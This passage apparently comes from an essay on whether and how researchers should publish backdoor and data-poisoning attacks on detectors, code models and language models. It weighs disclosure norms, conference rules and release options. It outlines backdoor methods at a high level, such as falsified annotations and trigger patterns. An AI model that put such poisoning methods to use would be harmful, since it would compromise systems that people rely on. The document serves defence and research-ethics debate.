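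*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) describes an attack on models that work with program code. The researchers decided to keep the poisoned datasets and backdoored models private. They argue that the attack is not new in kind, since they took their triggers unchanged from published studies. They also say it lets an informed attacker succeed with less poisoned data, which they think defenders need to know. Of the four attack papers, this one has the most specific statement, because it covers both what the attacker gains and what the researchers withheld.

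Papers that don't introduce a new attack can also help attackers. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* acknowledges that better evaluation may expose the limits of current defences. The researchers still released their code, for use only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. By contrast, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* says direct harm is unlikely because its purpose is defensive. It answers "yes" to a conference checklist question about whether it discusses both positive and negative effects, but it covers the negative ones in only part of a sentence.

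### A survey of language-model security papers

A few statements cannot show what is normal in a field. The nearest systematic evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. The researchers found them by searching the main archive of NLP research for "security" together with terms such as "backdoor" and "adversarial".

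For each paper, they looked for an ethics section, then checked other parts where ethics might be discussed, and finally searched the whole text for words beginning with "ethic". They also checked whether links to code worked and led to any code.

| Finding | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 51% (41 papers) |
| Mentioned possible misuse | 37% |
| No usable public code | 36% |
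| Reported coordinated disclosure | 0% |

Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse more often than papers on other attacks. Papers on defences more often claimed that the work carried no risk, although one warned that attackers could study its method to evade it.

Coordinated disclosure means telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it, to give them time to respond. The 0% covers only what researchers reported, so some may have contacted a vendor without mentioning it. Lent and colleagues also note that many of the papers attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, or older public models such as BERT. Even after a warning, a vendor may need to retrain the model, which can be too expensive.

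The same difficulty applies to detectors. Dunnett and colleagues implanted backdoors in their own copies of public designs, so there was no faulty product to report. A company such as Ultralytics could warn its users about models from unknown sources, but it could not fix the weakness with a software update, because any detector that learns from examples can learn from false ones.

Lent and colleagues consider missing code a shortcoming. They argue that attackers will find time to rebuild a published attack, while defenders are usually too busy. They therefore recommend that researchers release code where appropriate, and that those who decide against it explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all. By this standard, Liu and colleagues were right to consider releasing their code but should have explained the risks.

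The sample of 80 papers includes 70 of the about 200 security papers that a separate search found at the main NLP conferences and journals. It includes none from computer-vision conferences, which have their own review rules, so the percentages may not hold for research on object detectors. Lent and colleagues suspect that things are worse among papers without peer review, but they did not measure this.

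## Does publishing an implantation method help defenders more than attackers?

Researchers can state the case for publishing an attack in a sentence or two, but it rests on five separate premises:

1. Attackers would find the method anyway.
2. Secrecy would not last.
3. Defenders need the details of the method.
4. Defenders can act on those details.
5. Attackers gain little extra from publication.

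If all five are true, publication helps defenders and gives attackers almost nothing. If attackers do gain something, the argument can still hold, but only if defenders gain more. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which describes an attack on one type of language model, gives a typical short version of the argument. It says that determined adversaries could discover such threats independently, so withholding the findings would leave practitioners unaware of them.

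*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. The paper followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics pointed to computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after warning the vendor. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

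Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the norms for disclosing software flaws would suit AI research. Their framework compares the harm that publication makes easier with the harm it helps prevent. It leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth, so finding that publication would help cause more harm than it prevents does not by itself settle whether to publish.

### Would attackers find the method anyway?

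An attacker who never sees the paper might still invent the method, learn it from another attacker or read about it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession.

The best evidence that people can invent these methods independently is that *Dangerous Cloaking* and BadDet appeared within months of each other in 2022, and both hid people by deleting their boxes from the annotations. BadDet described the field as unexplored, which suggests that it did not build on *Dangerous Cloaking*. The idea is also simple. Anyone who knows that a classifier can learn a false label for images with a trigger might think of falsifying a detector's annotations in the same way.

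But both groups were professional researchers, so the coincidence is weak evidence about what criminals could invent. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. An intelligence agency could probably have invented BadDet+, but a dishonest employee of a data supplier probably could not. Even specialists took more than three years after BadDet to publish a diagnosis of its duplicate boxes and a way to remove them.

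Supporters of publication can reply that attackers don't need the best method, since the original BadDet attacks are already in two public toolkits. This is a good reply when a new paper only repeats an old attack in a different form, but not when a paper's main claim is that older attacks fail, because an attacker who relied on those would fail too.

Some researchers also defend publishing on the grounds that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because, if ten groups discovered a dangerous method, each could justify publishing it by pointing to the other nine. They think researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.

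They also recommend judging a line of research as a whole, because later papers may fix the weaknesses of the first. Someone who assessed BadDet in 2022 might have found its misclassification attack too unreliable to worry about. In 2026, Dunnett and colleagues built on it to create an attack that replaced the true class almost every time.

Publication also helps defenders less if they would have discovered the method themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may be the most likely to make such discoveries. A large car maker may also be able to find the method itself, but a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded detector to count customers has no research team and depends on what others publish.

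### Does secrecy last?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this as "the enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces how this view became the consensus in computer security and discusses what AI researchers can learn from it.

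The paper concedes that hiding a design can make it harder to attack. But designers who rely on secrecy may feel safer than they are, and outsiders who could have found a flaw never see the design. The flaw also exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, so withholding the attack leaves the system vulnerable to the next person who finds the flaw.

The paper's best evidence comes from data anonymisation. Companies and governments used to publish records about people, including Netflix viewing histories and census data, after removing their names. Experts had voiced doubts for years, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers re-identified people in the published data. Although nobody has found a technique that gives perfect anonymity, organisations now seem less willing to publish such records, and researchers have developed differential privacy, a mathematical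 framework for limiting what published results reveal about any one person.

This history weakens the view that publishing an attack helps only if a complete fix exists. Companies could react to detector backdoors in a similar way, for example by no longer using models of unknown origin. This would cost them more than keeping records private costs an organisation, because they would still need a detector, and training one from scratch is expensive.

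Kerckhoffs's principle gives less support to publishing attacks than people sometimes assume. Under the principle, defenders should design systems that stay secure when everything except a small key is public. In a backdoor attack, the attacker benefits from such a design, because the implantation method can be public as long as the trigger stays secret. A defender who reads BadDet learns what kinds of backdoor to look for, but not which pattern activates the one in a particular model. The principle has a clearer implication for defences, because it is unsafe to rely on a scanner that works only while attackers don't understand it.

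*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* does not call for publishing everything immediately either. It reports that security researchers generally prefer to disclose flaws in stages. It also mentions that AI has been compared to biosecurity because flaws in both are hard to fix, and that scientists in biosecurity are more secretive.

Biologists and nuclear physicists have long debated "forbidden knowledge", meaning findings too dangerous to produce or share freely, and some ethicists want machine-learning researchers to have the same debate. Whether a finding is forbidden depends on what people in a given society would probably do with it, so the judgement can change over time. It can also apply to only part of a paper, because a rough description of an attack is much less useful to a criminal than a complete program with a trained model and a tutorial.

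By the same reasoning, secrecy is not necessarily futile, because others who could publish a method may not. Suppose three other groups are working on the same problem and each has a 30% chance of publishing within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.7³, or about 34%. In that case, a fourth group that stayed silent would keep the method out of print for the year.

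The value of such a delay depends on what defenders do with it. A software vendor can use a few weeks to write a patch. But if nobody is working on a defence against a new type of backdoor, withholding the method for a year only postpones the problem.

### What do defenders need to know?

Security researchers value attack papers because the papers help engineers find and fix bugs, show exactly what a system does and doesn't guarantee, and teach designers which mistakes to avoid. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* adds that a good attack paper should offer some insight beyond the attack itself, such as a way to reduce the damage.

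Papers on detectors make similar claims. Luo and colleagues call their disappearance attack a "useful tool" for examining how well detectors resist backdoors, and Liu and colleagues hope that DETOUR will help researchers evaluate their own models. But when Dunnett and colleagues repeated the disappearance attack, it was weak on some detectors, which makes it less useful for testing those detectors.

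Many papers aim only to raise awareness, which Lent and colleagues found to be the generally accepted justification in research on the security of language models. But a warning is most useful the first time. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between technologies with many hidden weaknesses, where each new discovery is valuable, and those with one obvious weakness, where another alarm is redundant. Detectors have both obvious and hidden weaknesses. Another paper showing that a backdoor can make a detector miss people would tell defenders nothing new, but few people would have guessed that a backdoor could slow a detector down by making it produce large numbers of false boxes.

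Defenders may also need different information than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build a bunker to survive one. Knowledge about backdoors is easier to use for defence. Even DistScan, a defence that needs no information about any trigger, had to be tested on models with working backdoors.

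### Can defenders act on what they learn?

Shevlane and Dafoe explain that software flaws are a favourable case for publication because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. They contrast this with a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of replacing the system with one that has no master key. Locksmiths, who were used to keeping such methods among themselves, called him irresponsible.

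An owner can fix a backdoor in a particular detector much like a software flaw, by deleting the file and installing a clean model, and a manufacturer can send a replacement to every camera that accepts updates. The general weakness is harder to fix, because any detector that learns from examples can also learn from false ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe list three factors that decide how much defenders can do. The first is how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem. Dunnett and colleagues' review of earlier work on object detectors covers eight papers on attacks, three on finding triggers or backdoors, and one on repairing a model. The review is not a complete count, but it suggests that attack papers have not yet led to as much work on repair.

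Another factor is whether an effective solution exists, which depends on whether the weakness is fundamental, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. In object detectors, the weakness is fundamental, scanners miss some backdoors, and repairs remain limited, although *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* proposed a new repair method in May 2026. However, a backdoor does nothing until someone shows the trigger to the camera, and a car's radar may still sense a person its object detector misses.

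The last factor is how hard it is to get a solution to everyone who needs it. A large website can protect all its users by changing its own code, but no single organization can do the same for everyone who uses a detector. Thousands of companies would have to change where they get their models and how they check them, and some would never hear about the problem.

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for thinking that AI differs from software has limited relevance to backdoors. They were mostly concerned with people who use AI to deceive others. For example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. A backdoor is an attack on an AI system, and replacing the model file or buying models more carefully is easier than changing how people trust each other. Their conclusion may still be right for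 backdoors, but the reason would be that backdoors have no easy general repair.

Even when no repair exists, people may have a right to know about a danger. Lent and colleagues discuss a hypothetical medical implant that has a security flaw and whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would respect the patients' right to make informed decisions, while silence would protect their peace of mind, and ethical theories support either choice. The operator of a suspicious detector is in a better position than these patients because they can switch it off, have a person watch the camera or buy another model, but only if someone tells them about the risk.

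### How much do attackers gain?

An attacker needs more than a published method. They also have to get the backdoor into a model that the victim will use, and someone has to bring the trigger into view. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a paper describing the method has low sufficiency, because it does not contain everything required to cause harm. The Ultralytics attacker already had code running on computers where people train detectors, and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Backdoor papers had been public for years by then, so a lack of published methods probably doesn't explain that choice. This is only one case, though, and other attackers may have different aims.

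Publishing a method helps attackers only if they read and understand the research. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it.

Some people in this zone have excellent access. A contractor who trains detectors every day has the software, the customer's trust and enough experience to follow a paper. If this contractor has a reason to cheat a customer, the method may be the only thing missing, so publishing it would help them a great deal.

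Who can benefit also depends on what researchers release. Shevlane and Dafoe expect scientific insights to matter most to highly skilled attackers, code to less skilled ones, and trained models to those who can't afford the computing power. Fine-tuning a detector takes fairly little computing power, so a trained model probably helps an attacker with some experience less than code does.

Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability, and cite Grover, a language model built to generate and detect fake news. When its makers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, those that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector had first trained on many of them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk. It found that different backdoors in language models can rely on the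 same internal features, which could help defenders find new backdoors but could also help attackers work out which features to avoid.

A simple calculation shows how the gains on both sides interact. Suppose B backdoored detectors would cause harm in a year if nobody published the method, and publication adds E more. Suppose it also leads to a defence that nobody would have built otherwise, and that this defence stops a share s of all attacks. Publication reduces the total only if

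(B + E)(1 − s) < B, which means s > E / (B + E)

If B is 20 and E is 10, the defence has to stop more than a third of all attacks. If only half of all users adopt the defence, it has to stop more than two thirds of the attacks on those users. If E is 2, stopping 10% of all attacks would be enough.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Nobody has confirmed an attack with a backdoored detector on a real victim, so B may currently be close to zero. If it is, even a few extra attacks would outweigh the benefit of publishing. Supporters of publication therefore have to assume that there would be future attacks even if the method were not published.

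### When better security strengthens surveillance

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that whether preventing an attack is a benefit depends on who owns the system. A facial-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so making it more robust works against both.

They describe a possible arms race in which each improvement in security leads to more invasive surveillance. Protesters cover their faces, and the state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state uses a newly released toolkit to resist the patterns. When the protesters try specially printed glasses, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

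Albert and colleagues discuss misleading a finished model with altered inputs, finding out whether a person's picture was in its training data, and extracting private information from it. They do not discuss backdoors, for which the objection is much weaker. Anyone can put on a mask, but a backdoor works only if someone has tampered with the model, and protesters rarely have access to a police camera's software. People who do have access are more likely to be insiders, suppliers or foreign intelligence agencies. Protesters lose nothing when a backdoor known only to those people is removed.

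Protesters could in principle poison the photographs that a surveillance company collects from the web. They would probably control only a tiny share of the images, and none of the annotations. They would also have to tell each other what the trigger looks like without the police finding out.

The objection is stronger for the accidental weaknesses that TrojAI calls natural Trojans. If a detector misses people in long robes, protesters can evade it by wearing them, without tampering with anything. A scanner that searches for triggers may also find this weakness, which the operator can then remove. Research on backdoors could therefore make surveillance harder to evade, though mainly by improving defences rather than by publishing attacks.

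The same weakness could hide a pedestrian from a car, which makes it hard to argue that researchers should leave it alone. Albert and colleagues, who direct their recommendations mainly at companies, want vendors to refuse to harden a system against attack if the customer is likely to use it to violate human rights. This policy suits detectors well, because a car maker and a police force may use the same model for very different purposes.

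### Four cases

Whether the five premises hold depends on what researchers release. The table applies them to four things a group might make public.

| Premise | Definition of an attack | Runnable code | Unlabelled backdoored model on a public hub | Trigger for a named product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would find it anyway | yes | some would | only skilled ones | few would |
| Secrecy would not last | yes | yes, if the paper is detailed | no | not immediately |
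| Defenders need it | yes | often | no | only the manufacturer |
| Defenders can act on it | partly | partly | no | yes, given time |
| Attackers gain little | yes | not if the attack is new and stronger | no | no |

A definition describes what an attack does, for example that a trigger makes a detector miss a real object. An attacker learns a goal they could easily have thought of, and still has to work out how to reach it. Defenders gain more, because scanner designers learn which errors to search for. ODSCAN covers phantom objects, shifted boxes and wrong classes because its designers knew that backdoors could cause all of these. Defenders may have no general way to repair a backdoored detector, but they lose nothing by knowing what to look for, so definitions should be published.

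If runnable code is published, the first premise to become doubtful is that attackers gain little. Code for BadDet+ would add little for misclassification on YOLOv5, where the older BadDet attack works better. On FCOS, BadDet+ hides far more objects than older attacks do, so its code would help both attackers and testers. Whether to publish the code then depends on whether defenders can act on what they learn, which is the weakest part of the argument when it is applied to object detectors.

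Conditions of use do little to prevent the misuse of published attack code. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* released its code for defensive research only. That may guide honest users, but it won't stop someone who already intends to break the law. Before publishing code for a new and clearly stronger attack, researchers should be able to name a defence that people can use against it. Otherwise, they should share the code only with people who test defences.

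In the third case, a research group uploads a person detector with a backdoor to a public hub under an ordinary name, perhaps to see whether anyone notices. The premises about defenders fail completely here, because nobody can study the model as an example of a backdoor without knowing that it has one. The people who download it become test subjects without their consent, and some will fine-tune it and pass the backdoor on. If the group later describes the trigger in a paper, every reader can use it against the people who downloaded the model.

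Labelled models, such as those NIST released from TrojAI, offer the scientific benefit without this harm. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* suggests that researchers don't always need to release even labelled models. It makes its analysis code public but withholds the backdoored models and poisoned data to reduce the risk of misuse. According to the paper, others can still replicate the work with published attacks and the training details it provides. A group that wants to test a hub's security checks could ask the operator for permission and remove the model before anyone downloads it.

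The fourth case is a trigger shown to work against a named commercial product. Suppose researchers discover that a certain print on a T-shirt makes one brand of security camera miss the wearer. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows this, but ordinary burglars do not, and they could hardly find out without access to the model. After publication, they would only need to buy the shirt. Attackers gain more here than in any other case, because using the trigger takes no skill.

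But defenders can also do more here than in the other cases, because one manufacturer is responsible for the product and can replace the model in every camera that receives updates. This case is therefore the most like an ordinary software flaw of the four, and the usual practice in computer security suits it well. Researchers warn the manufacturer, wait for the replacement and then publish.

The order matters because attackers can be fast. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of all widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so the typical software flaw is probably less urgent. But wearing a T-shirt that triggers a backdoor is easier than using most software exploits.

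If the manufacturer no longer exists or the cameras can't receive updates, the case resembles the master keys. The owners should know that their cameras are unsafe so that they can replace them. They need the model number and credible evidence of the problem, which an independent laboratory could provide, but they don't need to know the trigger.

### Publishing a detection method alongside the attack

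Researchers sometimes publish a defence with the attack, hoping to help defenders more than attackers. This practice is uncommon in at least one neighbouring field. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 27 released source code or prompts. Only 4 of those 27 reported specific countermeasures, such as warning those affected, restricting access or giving defenders advice on language models. The number rises to 11 if general advice is included.

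Chan and colleagues set a better example at the start of research on detector backdoors by publishing a defence, Detector Cleanse, together with BadDet. But in a later test, it did little better than guessing, so it did not offset the attack for long, if it ever did. A weak defence can also do harm if it reassures people who would otherwise have been careful.

*BaDExpert* (2023), which proposed a way to recognise triggered images, is franker about this problem. It warns that its method, like most defences against backdoors, comes without any guarantee, and it calls the field a "cat-and-mouse game". The researchers also designed an attack specifically against their own method to test it. Such a test is the best evidence a paper can offer that its defence will still work after publication, although the attack may then be useful to others.

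Shevlane and Dafoe see this risk as one reason not to make detection systems freely available. Kerckhoffs's principle supports releasing them, because outsiders can't check a scanner they never see. TrojAI's testers found a workable compromise by keeping some of the test models secret, so the teams could publish how their scanners worked but couldn't tune them to the test.

A detection method matters most when researchers are deciding whether to publish attack code. They should publish a definition of the attack even without one. A detection method does not justify releasing a backdoored model without a label, because people who trust the model may never scan it, and a label would protect them better. If a product has a known trigger, its owners mainly need a replacement model and a way to check whether their camera has received it.

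Publishing attack code helps defenders more than attackers only if the defence works on that attack, even when the attacker has read about the defence, and enough people use it. In the earlier calculation with 20 existing and 10 extra attacks, a scanner that catches 80% of backdoors would stop 40% of all attacks if half of users ran it, which is above the required third. If only a quarter ran it, it would stop 20%, and publishing the attack would do more harm than good.

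## Ways to release a method, and the rules that apply

A research group with a new attack can choose something between publishing everything and nothing. The table compares six options, most of which researchers can combine. It makes sense to start cautiously, because a group can release more later but can't recall code that others have downloaded.

| Form of release | Risk it lowers | Cost in reproducibility | Who runs it |
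|---|---|---|---|
| Warning affected parties first | someone uses a known trigger or poisoned file before its owner can act | a delay of some months | the researchers and the owner |
| Delaying the code | attackers copy the method before defenders are ready | nobody can fully check the results in the meantime | the researchers, sometimes with the conference |
| Publishing with a working defence | attacks on people who use the defence | none | the researchers |
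| Describing the attack without code or triggers | use by people who can't write the code themselves | others must rebuild the attack and may get it wrong | the researchers |
| Giving vetted researchers access | use by anyone outside the group | only the group can check the results | a university, agency or company |
| Releasing backdoored models only with labels | someone deploys one by accident | none | the researchers and the model hub |

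Holding back code makes results harder to check, as happened with Detector Cleanse. How much protection it gives depends on the attack. A competent programmer could write BadDet's attacks from the description, because they consist of a few changes to an annotation list. AnywhereDoor trains a second network alongside the detector, so withholding its code would probably stop more people. Leaving out the trigger usually hinders checking less than leaving out the code, because anyone who repeats the experiment can choose another pattern.

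A group that delays releasing its code should state what it is waiting for. A fixed date is simple, but it may arrive before anyone has tested a defence. Waiting until a defence has been tested successfully is safer, provided the group also sets a date to review the decision.

Vetted access requires someone to decide who qualifies. A small laboratory may struggle to answer requests once the student who wrote the code has left, and researchers without a university address may be shut out. NIST's sealed tests in TrojAI avoided some of these problems because the teams never received the hidden models. A laboratory could run similar tests on one server. Outside teams would learn whether their scanners work, but they would have to trust the laboratory's account of what the models contain.

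Labels protect people who download a model directly, but someone may fine-tune it and upload the result without the label. Publishing the trigger lets later users test for the backdoor, but it also lets others activate it.

Uploading an unlabelled backdoored detector to see who notices would be much like an earlier experiment on the Linux kernel. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted vulnerable code changes without asking the kernel's developers, who objected when they found out. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers about research ethics, and nine mentioned this case when explaining why conferences had become more sensitive to ethical issues.

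### When coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the researchers and the vendor often agree on a timetable, and the publication includes advice on fixing the flaw. Lent and colleagues recommend giving 60 to 90 days' notice. If there is no vendor to tell and criminals are likely to exploit the flaw, researchers can limit their report to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates the response to security incidents, or another trusted group.

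This works reasonably well for a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model, because somebody controls the file and can withdraw it. A similar process followed the discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large public dataset of images and captions, although that case involved no backdoor or attack. The dataset's makers took it offline, which protected future users, but developers who had already trained models on it still had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk. Withdrawing a poisoned detection dataset would likewise not fix detectors already trained on it.

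A researcher who finds a backdoor in a downloaded detector should contact the hub that hosts it before contacting the uploader, because the uploader may be the attacker. The hub can remove the file and may be able to tell people who downloaded it.

Coordinated disclosure can also suit a new technique if it works against a particular product. Lent and colleagues give the example of Carlini and colleagues, who found a way to steal part of a commercial language model in 2024. Carlini's team told OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

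A general method such as BadDet+ has no single recipient who could fix the weakness it exploits. The people who designed FCOS or Faster R-CNN do not control the copies that others train, and no patch would remove the weakness. Each design the researchers test also adds possible recipients. Lent and colleagues point out that disclosure depends on personal contact, which does not scale to large experiments. They still recommend a best effort, such as emailing a model's makers or opening an issue on the platform that hosts it. The most useful people to tell about a detector backdoor are probably those who run model hubs or build scanners, because they can act without changing the detector's design.

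Warnings can also do harm. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) notes that patients who learn of a flaw in a medical implant might have it removed and lose its benefits, even if no attacker would have exploited the flaw. A factory may make its workers less safe if one scanner's alarm leads it to switch off a detector meant to keep machines away from people. Anyone who issues a warning should therefore say how strong the evidence is and what the owner can use in the meantime.

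### What conferences require

Conferences influence what researchers release because they can make acceptance depend on it. A paper on detector backdoors might go to a security conference, such as USENIX Security or the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, or to a machine-learning conference, such as NeurIPS or ICML.

USENIX has the strictest rule on openness. Every paper submitted to its 2027 symposium must have an appendix that explains how to get the code, data and models behind the main results, or why the researchers can't provide them. If the material can be public, the researchers must release it for the paper to be accepted. USENIX allows them to keep material private because of "adversarial risk", but still asks them to share it with reviewers, who must keep it as confidential as the manuscript. Reviewers can then check an attack without its code becoming public, though readers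 can't repeat that check after publication.

The ethics rules, by contrast, have loosened. USENIX made an ethics section compulsory in 2025, which surprised many researchers. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20% of papers in the first round were rejected, mainly for lacking one. For 2026, USENIX required researchers to attest that they had considered the ethics of their work and asked for an analysis of everyone it might affect. For 2027, USENIX only encourages an ethics appendix, though its chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. A group must therefore explain why it withholds its attack code, but not why it releases it.

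Researchers may also have found the 2026 rules confusing. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, any paper whose material was not public faced immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. According to a summary of the call for papers, however, USENIX would accept an explanation instead. A researcher who read only the policy might have released dangerous code for fear of rejection.

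The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy puts more weight on harm. For 2027, it strongly encourages researchers to share their material but requires only that they fill in an ethics field on the submission form. Researchers who develop a new kind of attack should discuss in detail whether and how others could use it to cause harm. Those who find a vulnerability in a deployed system must disclose it by the deadline for answering the reviewers, except in unusual cases. This rule would cover a backdoor discovered in a commercial camera, but would hardly affect researchers who implanted one in their own copy of FCOS.

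Researchers can also ask the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy to check their code after it accepts their paper. The symposium allows delayed release, for example of exploits under embargo, but will not evaluate material that will never be public. A group that wants to share its code only with vetted researchers therefore cannot get this check. The final files must go into a permanent archive, and a GitHub page does not count. Permanent archiving is good for science, but it means that researchers cannot withdraw a release that turns out to be a mistake.

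USENIX can hold back a paper from its first 2027 round until 11 August, almost seven months after the final version is due. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy publishes accepted papers as soon as the final version is ready. Both conferences let researchers post a preprint during review, and holding back the conference version achieves little once a preprint is public.

The NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics asks for both safeguards and reproducibility without saying which comes first. Models with a high risk of misuse need safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, and researchers who expose a flaw in a system should follow its owner's disclosure procedure. Every paper should also provide enough information to reproduce its results, which can include code and trained weights. Under this wording, a group could describe its attack fully but restrict access to the backdoored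 models. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" on its checklist is usually not a reason for rejection. It publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, so researchers who want to keep a trigger private should not mention it in their replies to reviewers.

ICML did not count the impact statement towards the page limit in 2026, so a lack of space does not justify limiting it to three sentences. ICML also made researchers responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where it applies.

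Few of these rules let ethics reviewers make the final decision. Hantke and colleagues explain that at security conferences with an ethics committee, one or two members look at papers that reviewers have flagged, question the researchers and make a recommendation, but the programme chairs decide. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS cannot reject a paper either. All of them see the work after the researchers have built the attack and perhaps posted it online, so they have more influence over the code than over the idea.

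Outsiders will find it hard to identify cases where someone withheld an attack on a vision model. A group that stays silent leaves no record, and NeurIPS makes rejected papers public only if the researchers agree, so any count of withheld attacks would probably be too low. The known examples come from outside computer vision, such as the backdoored code models whose makers kept them private.

### Official guidance and law

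The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy refers researchers to the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical principles for research on computer systems. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without naming a replacement. Some researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed found the report hard to apply and too focused on the problems of its time.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Backdoor poisoning is one of its categories. It also describes defences and their limits. The taxonomy gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary guidance and does not cover when to publish an attack.

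Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it regulates products. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). A company that fine-tunes a downloaded detector for a high-risk use would therefore have to consider whether the download contains a backdoor.

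The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars fall largely outside Article 15 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval law.

Neither the taxonomy nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act governs the publication of research. The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 15 may still affect what researchers share, because companies that must check for poisoned models will want scanners, and scanner makers need backdoored models for testing. Sealed tests like NIST's could meet that need without releasing new attack code.

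### A worked example

Suppose a university laboratory has developed a new disappearance attack. By altering 5% of the training images, the attack makes the FCOS detector miss 95% of people who carry the trigger, far more than earlier attacks that change only the data. The laboratory has also built a scanner that detects 60% of the backdoored models. The laboratory ran all its experiments on its own copies of public detectors, so no company has a faulty product to fix.

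The laboratory starts by listing everyone the release could affect, including operators of detectors, model hubs, scanner developers, other researchers, possible attackers, and people who might walk in front of a machine that fails to detect them. The people in this last group have the most to lose, and nobody will consult them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) helps with this kind of analysis and counts disclosing tools and methods to malicious actors among the ways research can cause harm.

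Next, the laboratory estimates the effect of each release with the formula from the previous section. To justify a release, a defence has to stop more than E / (B + E) of all attacks, where B is the number of harmful attacks without publication and E is the number that publication adds. The laboratory guesses that B is 20, and that E would be 10 with the code and 3 with only a description of the method. If 30% of users run the scanner, it stops 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of attacks. That is more than the 3 / 23 = 13% required to release the description, but less than the 10 / 30 = 33% required to release the code. If 60% of users ran the scanner, it would stop 36% of attacks, just enough to justify releasing the code.

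This calculation credits the attack paper with the scanner's entire benefit, which is fair only if people would not trust or use a scanner without knowing what it was built to find. The result also depends heavily on B. If there would be only two attacks without publication, the description would need a defence that stops 3 / 5, or 60%, of attacks, and the laboratory should publish only what the attack does and how to scan for it. Since nobody knows B, the laboratory asks several outside experts for estimates. They mostly agree with its guess, so it settles on the description.

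It decides to submit the paper to the second round of USENIX Security 2027, where papers appear on the first day of the symposium. It does not post a preprint.

| Date | What the laboratory shares | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2027 | the paper | the conference, in confidence |
| 26 January 2027 | a summary of the attack, and the scanner | model hubs and scanner developers |
| 29 January 2027 | attack code and backdoored models | the assigned reviewers, in confidence |
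| February to July 2027 | results of testing other teams' scanners on its models | those teams |
| 11 August 2027 | the paper and the scanner, without the attack code | everyone |
| August 2028 | a decision on the code and labelled models | everyone |

The hubs get 197 days' notice, more than twice the 90 days at the upper end of the range Lent and colleagues recommend. They can use the time to run the scanner on popular person detectors. In its appendix for the conference, the laboratory cites adversarial risk as the reason for withholding the code.

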